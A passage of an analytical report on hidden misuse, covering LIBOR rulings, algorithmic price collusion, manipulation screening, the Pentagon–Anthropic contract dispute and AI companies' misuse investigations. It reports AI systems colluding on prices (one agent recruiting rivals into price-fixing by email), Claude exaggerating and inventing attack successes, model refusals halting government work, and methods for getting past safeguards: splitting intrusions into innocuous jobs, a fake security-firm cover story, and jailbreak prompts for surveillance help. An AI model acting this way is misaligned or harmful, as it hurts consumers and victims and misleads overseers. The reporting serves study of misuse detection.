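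On 23 July 2025 the Supreme Court quashed both convictions. Hayes had admitted asking for figures that suited him but said he had only wanted submitters to choose from the range of rates they honestly believed in. The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a figure could not be genuine if the submitter took any account of a trading advantage. Leggatt ruled that this was wrong because a submission was an opinion, which was false only if the submitter did not hold it, and only the jury could decide whether he did. He added that there had been "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted.

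The same problem affected the other trials. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) conceded in its *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025) that five more convictions might be unsafe. The Court of Appeal quashed those five on 7 October 2026, and the SFO did not oppose the appeals, according to ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026). *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that two days later the court also quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty and later argued that he had done so on the wrong legal basis. That left one of the nine convictions, that of Peter Johnson, who had also pleaded guilty. The SFO had said it considered his conviction safe.

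These rulings do not mean that the submissions were honest. The FSA had fined Barclays under its general principles for businesses, which did not require proof of fraud, so the fine and the rulings are compatible. But the rulings show how hard it is to punish a distortion hidden in a matter of judgement. A jury might reasonably have convicted or acquitted one Barclays submitter, who told the FSA that he had moved his figures by a basis point or two to please traders, but also that he thought the bank could still have borrowed at those rates.

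Parliament created a specific offence of making misleading statements to influence a benchmark in 2012, but prosecutors must still prove that the statement was false or misleading. Regulators made more difference by changing how benchmarks work. The dollar rate that replaced LIBOR is calculated from actual overnight loans secured on US government debt. A trader who wants to move it has to make real trades at bad prices, and those trades leave a record outside the trader's own bank.

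### How prices rise without an agreement

Connolly had to ask somebody for a favour, and his email became evidence. Pricing software may be able to keep prices high without any such request, and so without leaving that kind of evidence.

Two petrol stations on the same road might each make £100 a day at a high price and £60 a day at the competitive price. If one cuts its price, it makes £150 on the first day, but the other then matches the cut and both make £60. The first station gains £50 once and then makes £40 less every day, so it is worse off by the second day of matching. If both owners foresee this, neither cuts, even if they have never met or spoken. Economists call this tacit collusion. Among people it tends to be fragile, because they misread each other, get impatient or take on new managers.

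Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software could learn it unaided. They let two programs set prices in a simulated market, again and again. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table of estimates of how much profit every possible price would bring in the long run, given the prices that both firms had charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, that meant 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. At first the programs often chose prices at random, and then they relied increasingly on whatever had paid best. After each round, a program revised the estimate for the price it had just charged:

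new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, which was 0.95 in the main experiment, is the weight it gives to future profit. The researchers measured the result as

Δ = (π − πₙ) / (πₘ − πₙ),

where π is the average profit the programs ended up with, πₙ the profit under ordinary competition and πₘ the profit of a monopoly. Competition gives 0 and a perfect cartel gives 1. The programs typically ended up between 0.7 and 0.9. With three firms the figure fell to 0.64 and with four to 0.56, which is still far from competition.

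High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and the first program usually lost more than it gained from its cut. Over the next few rounds, both prices rose again. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, although nobody had designed them to and they could communicate only through prices.

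### AI traders and language models

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, moved the experiment to a financial market. Their programs, also based on Q-learning, received private information about an asset's value and decided how much of it to trade. Competing traders would trade heavily on such information until the price reflected it and the profit disappeared. The programs learned to trade less heavily, so the price reflected the information more slowly and the programs made more money at the expense of everyone else.

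The programs came to trade cautiously in two ways. When there was little random trading, a program could detect from the price that a rival had traded too heavily, and it retaliated by trading heavily itself, the same kind of punishment as in the pricing experiments. When random trading made the price too noisy for that, the caution came from a flaw in how the programs learned. If heavy trading happened to produce a large loss, a program abandoned it before trying it enough to learn that it was profitable on average. All the programs had this flaw, so none of them traded heavily. The researchers call the first route artificial intelligence and the second artificial stupidity. The second is particularly awkward for regulators because there is no retaliation to look for.

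Language models learn to price high much faster than Q-learning programs, which typically need hundreds of thousands of rounds, too many to be practical for a shop. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano's, with instructions to seek long-run profit and no mention of collusion. Two copies reached prices well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. When the instructions pointed out that lower prices usually bring more sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. The models also kept written notes between rounds, and under the instructions that led to higher prices, they wrote more often about avoiding price wars.

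Models several generations newer than GPT-4 can also collude by messaging each other. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which models manage competing vending machines and can email each other. In February 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, told to make as much money as it could, had recruited its rivals into a price-fixing arrangement. An email proposing to fix prices is much easier for an investigator to recognise than two programs silently matching prices.

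American law forbids agreements to fix prices, and European law also covers looser forms of coordination, but both allow a firm to observe its rivals and adapt to them. It would be hard to order a shop to ignore its rivals' prices. Prosecutors can act when people agree to use software to fix prices, as they did in 2015 against David Topkins, who had agreed with other online poster sellers to coordinate their pricing algorithms. If two programs come to coordinate prices without any human agreement, there is no agreement to prove, so in Becker's terms the chance of conviction is zero.

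Software that punishes rivals' price cuts may not be misuse, because misuse requires somebody to act deliberately. A company comes close to misuse if it discovers what its software is doing and leaves it running. But if nobody at the company has looked, no insider could report the behavior, and an investigator who seized every email would find no evidence of it.

### From simulations to real markets

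The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, couldn't see which stations used pricing software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and respond to rivals faster. Stations with no nearby competitor did not raise their margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one adopted it and rose if both did. An earlier version of the study estimated that rise at 28 per cent. The rise took about a year to appear, which fits the idea that the software was learning. The main weakness is that the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and never examined the software itself.

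Fast pricing software can also raise prices without learning to punish rivals for price cuts. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied five online shops selling allergy medicines, some of which updated their prices once a week and others within hours. A slow shop knows that a fast one will undercut any price it sets, so it gains little by cutting its price, and both end up charging more than they would if they updated prices at the same speed. Brown and MacKay estimated that prices were about 5 per cent higher as a result. Because each shop was only responding to its rivals' technology, a test for collusion would rightly find none.

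Sceptics doubt that the simulations tell us much about real firms. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue that Q-learning is too slow and too dependent on favourable settings to threaten competition. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found that programs that had learned to collude with one partner often stopped when paired with a different one. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that prices fell much closer to the competitive level when the programs also learned from estimates of what they would have earned at prices they had not charged.

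These are good objections to Q-learning. Language models weaken the objection about speed, and probably the one about partners, since firms may well buy the same few models. The sceptics have a stronger case about financial markets. Dou and colleagues' result comes from a simulation with a handful of similar traders, while a real market has many firms with different software, and nobody has yet shown the same effect in actual trading. If the effect did exist there, it would look like a slightly less efficient market, and it is unclear whether anyone would notice.

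### Searching for manipulation in a million windows

Regulators have much better data than they did in 2005. In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail records every order for shares and share options, including cancelled ones. In the European Union and Britain, firms must report suspicious orders and trades to the regulator. Exchanges also run their own software to look for known tricks such as spoofing, in which a trader places large orders to make others think the price is about to move, then cancels them before anyone can accept. According to *AIMM-X* (Neela, 2026), exchanges' systems detect such schemes with reasonable accuracy, but outsiders can't check this because the methods and data are proprietary.

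Having the data doesn't guarantee that anyone will spot the manipulation. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The official report that autumn mainly blamed one fund's large automated sale. Navinder Sarao had been spoofing the market from London that day, but American authorities didn't charge him until April 2015. His orders had been in the exchange's records all along, and a private trader who studied them tipped off the regulator.

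Manipulation is rare, so even a good screen runs into the same problem as the earlier detector of misuse in AI users' messages. Suppose a regulator divides a year's trading into a million windows, each covering one share for a short time, and 100 of them contain manipulation. A screen as accurate as that detector (90 per cent caught, 1 per cent wrongly flagged) again produces 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, if a fraction m of the windows contain manipulation, the screen catches a share d of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of alarms that are real is

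m × d / (m × d + (1 − m) × f).

To make half the alarms real, the regulator would have to cut f from 1 per cent to about 0.009 per cent.

False alarms do less damage here than in a search of users' messages. If an analyst needs an hour to examine each alarm, six analysts could clear the whole list in a year, and they would be reading trading records rather than private messages. A second screen with the same accuracy would leave 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones if its mistakes were unrelated to the first screen's. That is hard to achieve when both screens use only price data, because a takeover rumour can cause both to flag honest trading. The second screen therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as the traders' messages.

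Some recent AI systems try to supply this by combining prices with social media. *AIMM* (Neela, 2025) describes one that scores each share daily from 0 to 1, using the volume and mood of online posts, signs of automated accounts, near-identical messages and unusual trading. Neela tested it on 33 days of trading in individual shares, three of which counted as manipulation, all during the 2021 craze for GameStop and similar shares. The system missed all three at its default threshold of 0.5, but caught them at 0.2 with no false alarms.

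That second result is much weaker than it sounds. Even if the 30 ordinary days were a random sample, a system that wrongly flagged 9.5 per cent of such days would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them. At that rate, a million windows would yield about 95,000 false alarms. Neela also chose the system's settings knowing what had happened to GameStop, and invented the social media data to match published descriptions because the original data were no longer available. The paper's GameStop scores are also inconsistent, rising above 0.55 in one passage but peaking at 0.45 in another. Neela acknowledges most of these limits and says that proper calibration would need at least 100 known cases.

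The follow-up system, AIMM-X, flagged 233 suspicious periods in 24 shares during 2024. Nobody knows how many involved manipulation, and Neela presents the list as a guide to what people should examine, not as an accusation. Every new system's results are hard to verify because the known cases are the ones already caught. A system trained on them may get better at finding the same tricks while missing those nobody has noticed.

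If software that colludes silently sets off an alarm, investigators would have to examine a program instead of emails. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) that the law should ban pricing programs that punish rivals for competing, and that investigators should test programs for this directly. They could feed a program a simulated price cut and watch its response, as Calvano and colleagues did. This would work as long as the company had kept the version it was using at the time. But a company that isn't colluding also cuts its prices when a rival does. Investigators would have to show that the program cut prices further or for longer than was necessary to keep its customers, and the company's lawyers could dispute that for years.

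## The Pentagon, Anthropic and AI for domestic surveillance

Outsiders can at least see the prices that pricing software sets. When a government agency has a language model read data that the agency already holds or has bought, nothing changes outside its own computers. In 2026 this possibility led to an open fight between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over whether a company could forbid misuse in advance by contract. The fight did not begin with the discovery of a misuse, and it was doubtful that the company would ever find out if its customer broke the terms.

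### Data that nobody had time to read

American agencies have long held more personal data than their staff could read, and they can buy more. Apps and advertising firms record where phones go and what their owners look at, and brokers sell the records. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told a senator that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought.

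In practice, the effort of making sense of such data was people's main protection. One data set might show that a phone, identified only by a code, is at a certain house overnight and at an addiction clinic on Thursday evenings. Property records give the householder's name, and a third data set has her web browsing. If an analyst needed a working day to put together one such profile, profiling a million people would take 4,000 years at 250 working days a year. If a language model could compile each profile for a dollar (an invented price), all of them would cost $1 million.

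Older software could already match names and phone numbers. A language model can also read free text such as emails and caseworkers' notes, judge whether two differently worded records concern the same person, and answer questions about the result in plain English. It makes mistakes, such as merging the records of two people with the same name, and people can't correct a file they don't know exists.

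Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made much the same argument during the dispute. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a full picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up. Agencies were already pooling such records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement was receiving tax, Medicaid and airline passenger data from other agencies, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), and border officials had bought data from the online advertising industry. Pooling removes one of the slower steps in building such a picture, though it does not prove that anyone has run a language model over the data.

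Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using language models on foreign intelligence archives erodes the rules that protect Americans. This could happen with the rules on US person queries. Suppose an analyst asks a model to read a foreign target's messages and list everyone who seems to share the target's views. The answer may include an American whose name the analyst never typed. It is not obvious whether this would count as a US person query, and the Justice Department took months to answer a similar question about the FBI's unlogged filter.

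### Two limits in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with looser terms than the commercial product. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon showed no sign of objecting to these limits. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

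That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that his memo also told the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. That wording could cover refusals built into a model as well as clauses in a contract.

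Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary, traded draft clauses by email for three months. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on the 27th, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on the 26th. He said publicly that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

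The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Hegseth signed a formal designation on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Michael. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

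### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon. It published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes and listed laws and policies that already restrict surveillance. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Critics soon noticed that this did not stop the Pentagon from using personal data bought from brokers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

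On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording for its deal with the Pentagon, under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it had bought. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI's Sam Altman conceded that the original deal had been rushed. Tillipman attributes the change to public backlash, including a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, rather than to any formal legal review.

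The episode is some evidence for debating contracts in public. Outsiders spotted the gap over purchased data within days, before anyone had shown that the Pentagon had used that gap. By contrast, Congress and the courts took years to debate openly whether the NSA could collect everyone's phone records. But outsiders could only criticise the extracts that OpenAI chose to publish.

### Two rulings on two designations

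Hegseth had used two different procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misapplied a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government had dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and argued instead that it could not trust the company, citing its increasingly hostile manner in the press. Lin noted that officials were meanwhile discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

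The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit took the opposite view of the second designation. On 25 September it voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 law. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's assessment of the risk. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas warned that an overly constrained model might stop working and cause a military operation to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

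The judges disagreed about motive, but their accounts of the technology are easier to reconcile. As Lin found, Anthropic can't alter or switch off a copy of Claude running on military systems. But that copy can still refuse a task because of how Anthropic trained it, which worried the appeals court. The majority noted that refusals had stopped government users' work more than once. Lin had examined one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. A military customer can reasonably worry about refusals, but the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, so it has a chance to find them. The ban on mass surveillance was a separate matter because it existed only as a written restriction.

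On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from other dealings with Anthropic.

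### What a supplier can see

Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits, Anthropic would have had almost no way to tell whether the Pentagon was following them. Lin's order describes the usage policy as a purely contractual limit. Anthropic hands over the model and cannot see what the customer's staff type into it. Claude Gov gives each request a risk score that might reveal misuse, but the customer holds the scores and Anthropic cannot see them. The scoring software also cannot block anything.

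One reason Michael gave for the designation was that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He later said he was referring to a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to another software vendor. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Other suppliers have a good reason not to ask about military operations if one executive's question can contribute to a company losing its contracts.

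OpenAI says its arrangement is stronger because its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI controls. The software would include classifiers, which look for prohibited requests and would let OpenAI verify independently that the Pentagon respects its limits. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would also be involved. Tillipman thinks the software may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it could prevent misuse, whereas a lawsuit would come only afterwards.

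However, a classifier would struggle to detect this misuse. Summarising a thousand location records looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to people who attended a protest in Ohio. The request doesn't have to mention where the data came from, and an analyst can split a large job into many small ones. OpenAI's staff with security clearances might notice what a classifier misses, if they see enough of the work. They couldn't lawfully take classified details to the press, but they could tell cleared colleagues, an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. Those channels had done little to stop the collection of phone records. The published terms do not mention an outside auditor or require the Pentagon to report its own breaches.

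It is also unclear what would happen if OpenAI's software blocked something the Pentagon considered lawful. Altman told employees they do not get to make operational decisions. He hoped the government would put up with the safety software because OpenAI's models were the best, but he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

The penalty for a breach is also weak. OpenAI says it could end the contract, but by then the surveillance would have happened. Under standard federal contracts, a supplier in a dispute must usually keep working and seek money later. Tillipman adds that many AI deals seem to use a looser kind of agreement, in which the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. A supplier may also find it hard to leave. The *Washington Post* reported that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration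 would use its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement. In Becker's terms, both the chance of being caught and the penalty are small. The people under surveillance are not parties to the contract and would probably never learn of a breach. If they suspected one, they would have the same trouble proving it as the plaintiffs who challenged Section 702.

### What "lawful" leaves open

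Under a contract that permits "any lawful use", the government is the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret. The FISA Court approved the NSA's phone records programme nine years before it was ruled illegal. During those years, such a contract would probably have let the NSA analyse the records with a supplier's model.

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance laws as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen its limits. This addresses the objection in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that the Pentagon could rewrite its own policies. It offers less protection if the government secretly reinterprets an existing law. Fortune also quotes the blogger Mike Masnick, who argues that the deal allows domestic surveillance because it accepts Executive Order 12333. The order lets agencies collect communications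 abroad, and they can pick up Americans' messages in the process.

The amended wording also has a gap. It forbids "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking of Americans, but Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* asks what those words mean for Americans' details that turn up incidentally in a large data set. Suppose an analyst uses a model to look for foreign agents in a purchased file covering ten million phones, most of them American. The model has to examine all ten million, but the analyst can truthfully say that the Americans were not the target. Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results or setting rules for handling them when they appear.

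Anthropic's limit had the advantage of not depending on the government's view of the law. But "mass surveillance" is also a vague term. The company and the Pentagon could have argued indefinitely about whether a search covering ten thousand people qualified.

Pentagon contracts also don't cover most of the data described earlier, such as tax and Medicaid records, which belong to civilian agencies. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, has proposed a similar "any lawful" rule for civilian contracts. According to Tillipman, the draft would forbid AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies. That would remove a safeguard from the agencies with the most information about ordinary Americans.

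### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon says it has no interest in mass surveillance. It told OpenAI that it considers the practice illegal and has said it does not intend to use Claude for it, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objects to a private company having a say in how it uses AI. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company, and a company that imposes two limits today may add more. The government's lawyer warned the appeals court of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Michael also said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception, which, if true, was a bad idea for an army at war.

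The Pentagon is right that elected officials should decide what the military does, but that doesn't oblige a supplier to agree to every use. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a customer who distrusts a product can stop buying it, and Lin also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. If the Pentagon considers mass surveillance illegal and doesn't plan any, as it has said, a clause forbidding it should cause few problems beyond arguments over borderline cases.

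Anthropic's first argument was about reliability: it told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A manufacturer is well placed to judge that. Its other argument, that AI makes some currently lawful surveillance incompatible with democracy, is a political judgement. Anthropic may well be right, but it has no special authority on that question, and it could change its policy at any time.

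Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should settle the matter, rather than the two sides in a contract that binds only them. Some people in the industry agree, including Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who said people should not have to rely on trust in AI laboratories or intelligence agencies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. A statute would cover every supplier and any software the government writes for itself. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying many kinds of personal data without a court order, but the Senate did not take it up.

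This is the best of the three positions, but a ban alone would be hard to enforce, because officials could break it in secret, just as they could break a contract. The law would also have to require agencies to log what staff ask a model to do with Americans' data and to give someone outside the agency access to the logs.

### Britain's intelligence agencies

Legislators may also choose to exempt intelligence agencies from AI rules. In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), the London campaign group Privacy International tried to establish how British intelligence agencies use AI and which rules apply. It concludes that they appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that the systems can probably analyse people's sentiments, map their relationships, and track and predict their movements. The group compares the likely growth in surveillance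 power to the spread of the unencrypted internet in the 1990s. It also finds that the government exempts the intelligence agencies from many of its AI rules.

Privacy International had to piece together its account of how British intelligence agencies use AI from leaked documents, vague procurement notices and officials' speeches. Some of the evidence is firm. The heads of the CIA and MI6 wrote in 2024 that their agencies used AI for tasks including summarising material, and in 2025 the government gave an investment fund for national security technology another £330 million over four years. Neither fact shows what the agencies do with data about people in Britain. The claim that they operate with few guardrails is partly inferred from the lack of public information, and the group qualifies it with "appear" and "likely". British freedom of information law does not cover the agencies, so outsiders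 cannot easily check.

British law is stricter than American law about personal data that agencies buy. Under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, an agency generally needs a warrant to keep and examine a large set of personal data, even one it bought, if most of the people in it are of no interest to the agency. A minister issues the warrant, and a senior judge must approve it. Parliament relaxed the rules in 2024 for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as some public material. But AI weakens the assumption behind that change, because a model can combine many harmless public records into a profile that its subject would consider private.

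The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the agencies, can send inspectors to examine their records, which Anthropic could never do at the Pentagon. The inspectors could check how staff use a model if the agency has kept the questions staff asked it, but a list of the agency's data sets would not be enough.

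## What AI companies can see of hidden misuse by their users

When people use ChatGPT or Claude over the internet, what they type reaches the company's own servers. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon's staff ask its model, but it can see what many of its other customers ask. AI companies can therefore see some hidden harms that the victims can't. A dissident may not know that somebody is building software to track her, but if the builder asks a chatbot to fix the code, the company that runs the chatbot receives the request.

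### How a company finds misuse

Staff can't read millions of conversations a day, so companies screen them first with classifiers trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. These check both users' messages and the model's responses. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time of GPT-4, Clifford writes that if a filter keeps blocking someone's requests, the company may flag the account as high-risk, then warn the user, restrict their access or ban them.

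Many requests, such as translating a text or fixing code, could be either innocent or part of something worse. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), much of the harmful activity the company finds falls into this grey zone, so its investigators look for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each exchange alone. They link accounts that are active at the same hours, write in the same language or work on the same projects. Some leads come from outside the company. OpenAI and Meta have shared information about scammers with each other, and one scam network, probably in Cambodia, texted an OpenAI investigator.

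Once a company is confident that it has found misuse, it bans the accounts and may alert other companies, the authorities or the victims. Some cases also appear in public reports. OpenAI began publishing such reports in February 2024 and had reported more than 40 networks by October 2025. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian influence operation that hid behind false-front journalists and a think tank.

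### Surveillance tools that ran on other models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a group of banned ChatGPT accounts that the company named "Peer Review". Their operators wrote in Chinese during mainland Chinese business hours. They used ChatGPT to write what looked like sales pitches for a tool that would scan X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for calls to protest about human rights in China, and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. They also had it proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

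One of the accounts used ChatGPT to debug the tool's code, so investigators could see which models it used. The code most often referred to a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. OpenAI saw no sign that its own models powered the tool and could not tell whether, where or how anyone had used it. It also could not verify the sales pitches, which the sellers had reason to exaggerate.

OpenAI did not publish when the account holders started work on the tool or when it first noticed them, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. If the pitches were true, the tool was reporting on protesters before the ban.

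Later in 2025 OpenAI banned two more users with similar projects. One wanted promotional material for a social media "probe" that would look for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. The other, who probably had links to a government body, wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when certain people "classed as Uyghur-related" travelled. Neither user ran any monitoring through ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not confirm that a government agency had used either system.

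OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement from whom the company learned much more. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Investigators found matching hashtags and memes online, but hardly anyone had looked at them, and the most viewed meme on one site had 108 views.

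The user's other reports described harassment that had begun long before. In one case, operators had spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian. Journalists had documented that rumour in 2023, but OpenAI now had what looked like an account of it from the people responsible.

In all these cases the evidence came largely from the operators' paperwork. The refusal in October did not stop the campaign against Takaichi. If OpenAI had banned the user immediately, or if the user had written the status report without help, OpenAI would have had only a rejected request as evidence. Companies therefore have some reason to keep watching a suspicious account, but the user can go on getting help while they watch.

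### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

Anthropic saw more of its best-known misuse case because Claude carried out much of the attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

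The attackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The system split each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, that each looked legitimate on their own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Real security firms do give such tasks to AI, so neither the requests nor the cover story was odd in itself. The attackers chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

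The scale of the activity eventually exposed the attackers. At its peak the system sent thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several per second, faster than any human could type. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Over the next ten days Anthropic investigated the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It told the public in November.

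Two weeks is fast for discovering espionage, but it was long enough for the attackers to steal data. Anthropic did not publish how many victims had already noticed the intrusions. It could see only what passed through Claude, so it could not rule out that the group was also using other models. It also found signs that the attackers had handed their access to other teams, who may never have used Claude.

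Even the records Anthropic held needed checking, because Claude often exaggerated its successes to the attackers and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. An investigator who relied on Claude's reports would have counted break-ins that never happened.

### Surveillance requests that look like engineering

Classifiers and refusals are supposed to stop some misuse before an investigator gets involved. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested how well ChatGPT refuses requests for help with surveillance, using 110 prompts in seven categories, including camera networks, the profiling of individuals, and software that infers private facts such as a person's health. Half of the prompts were plain requests and half were jailbreaks, which try to get round a model's refusals, for example by presenting the request as fiction. Hussain entered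 each prompt on the public website between March and May 2026, without logging in, and a human reviewer read every answer.

ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests. When Hussain repeated the 22 failed requests with a stock jailbreak phrase in front, eight more succeeded. Of the 55 full jailbreaks, 40 succeeded. The full jailbreaks were thus only moderately more successful than the plain requests, though the comparison is inexact because the two sets covered different tasks.

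This is partly because surveillance is built from ordinary components. One prompt was for a system to recognise faces on 500 live camera feeds. An airport or a police force that tracks dissidents might want such a system, and both would use much the same hardware. ChatGPT was most helpful with prompts that combined several kinds of surveillance, answering 11 out of 12, and least helpful with those on disinformation and censorship, answering 8 out of 18.

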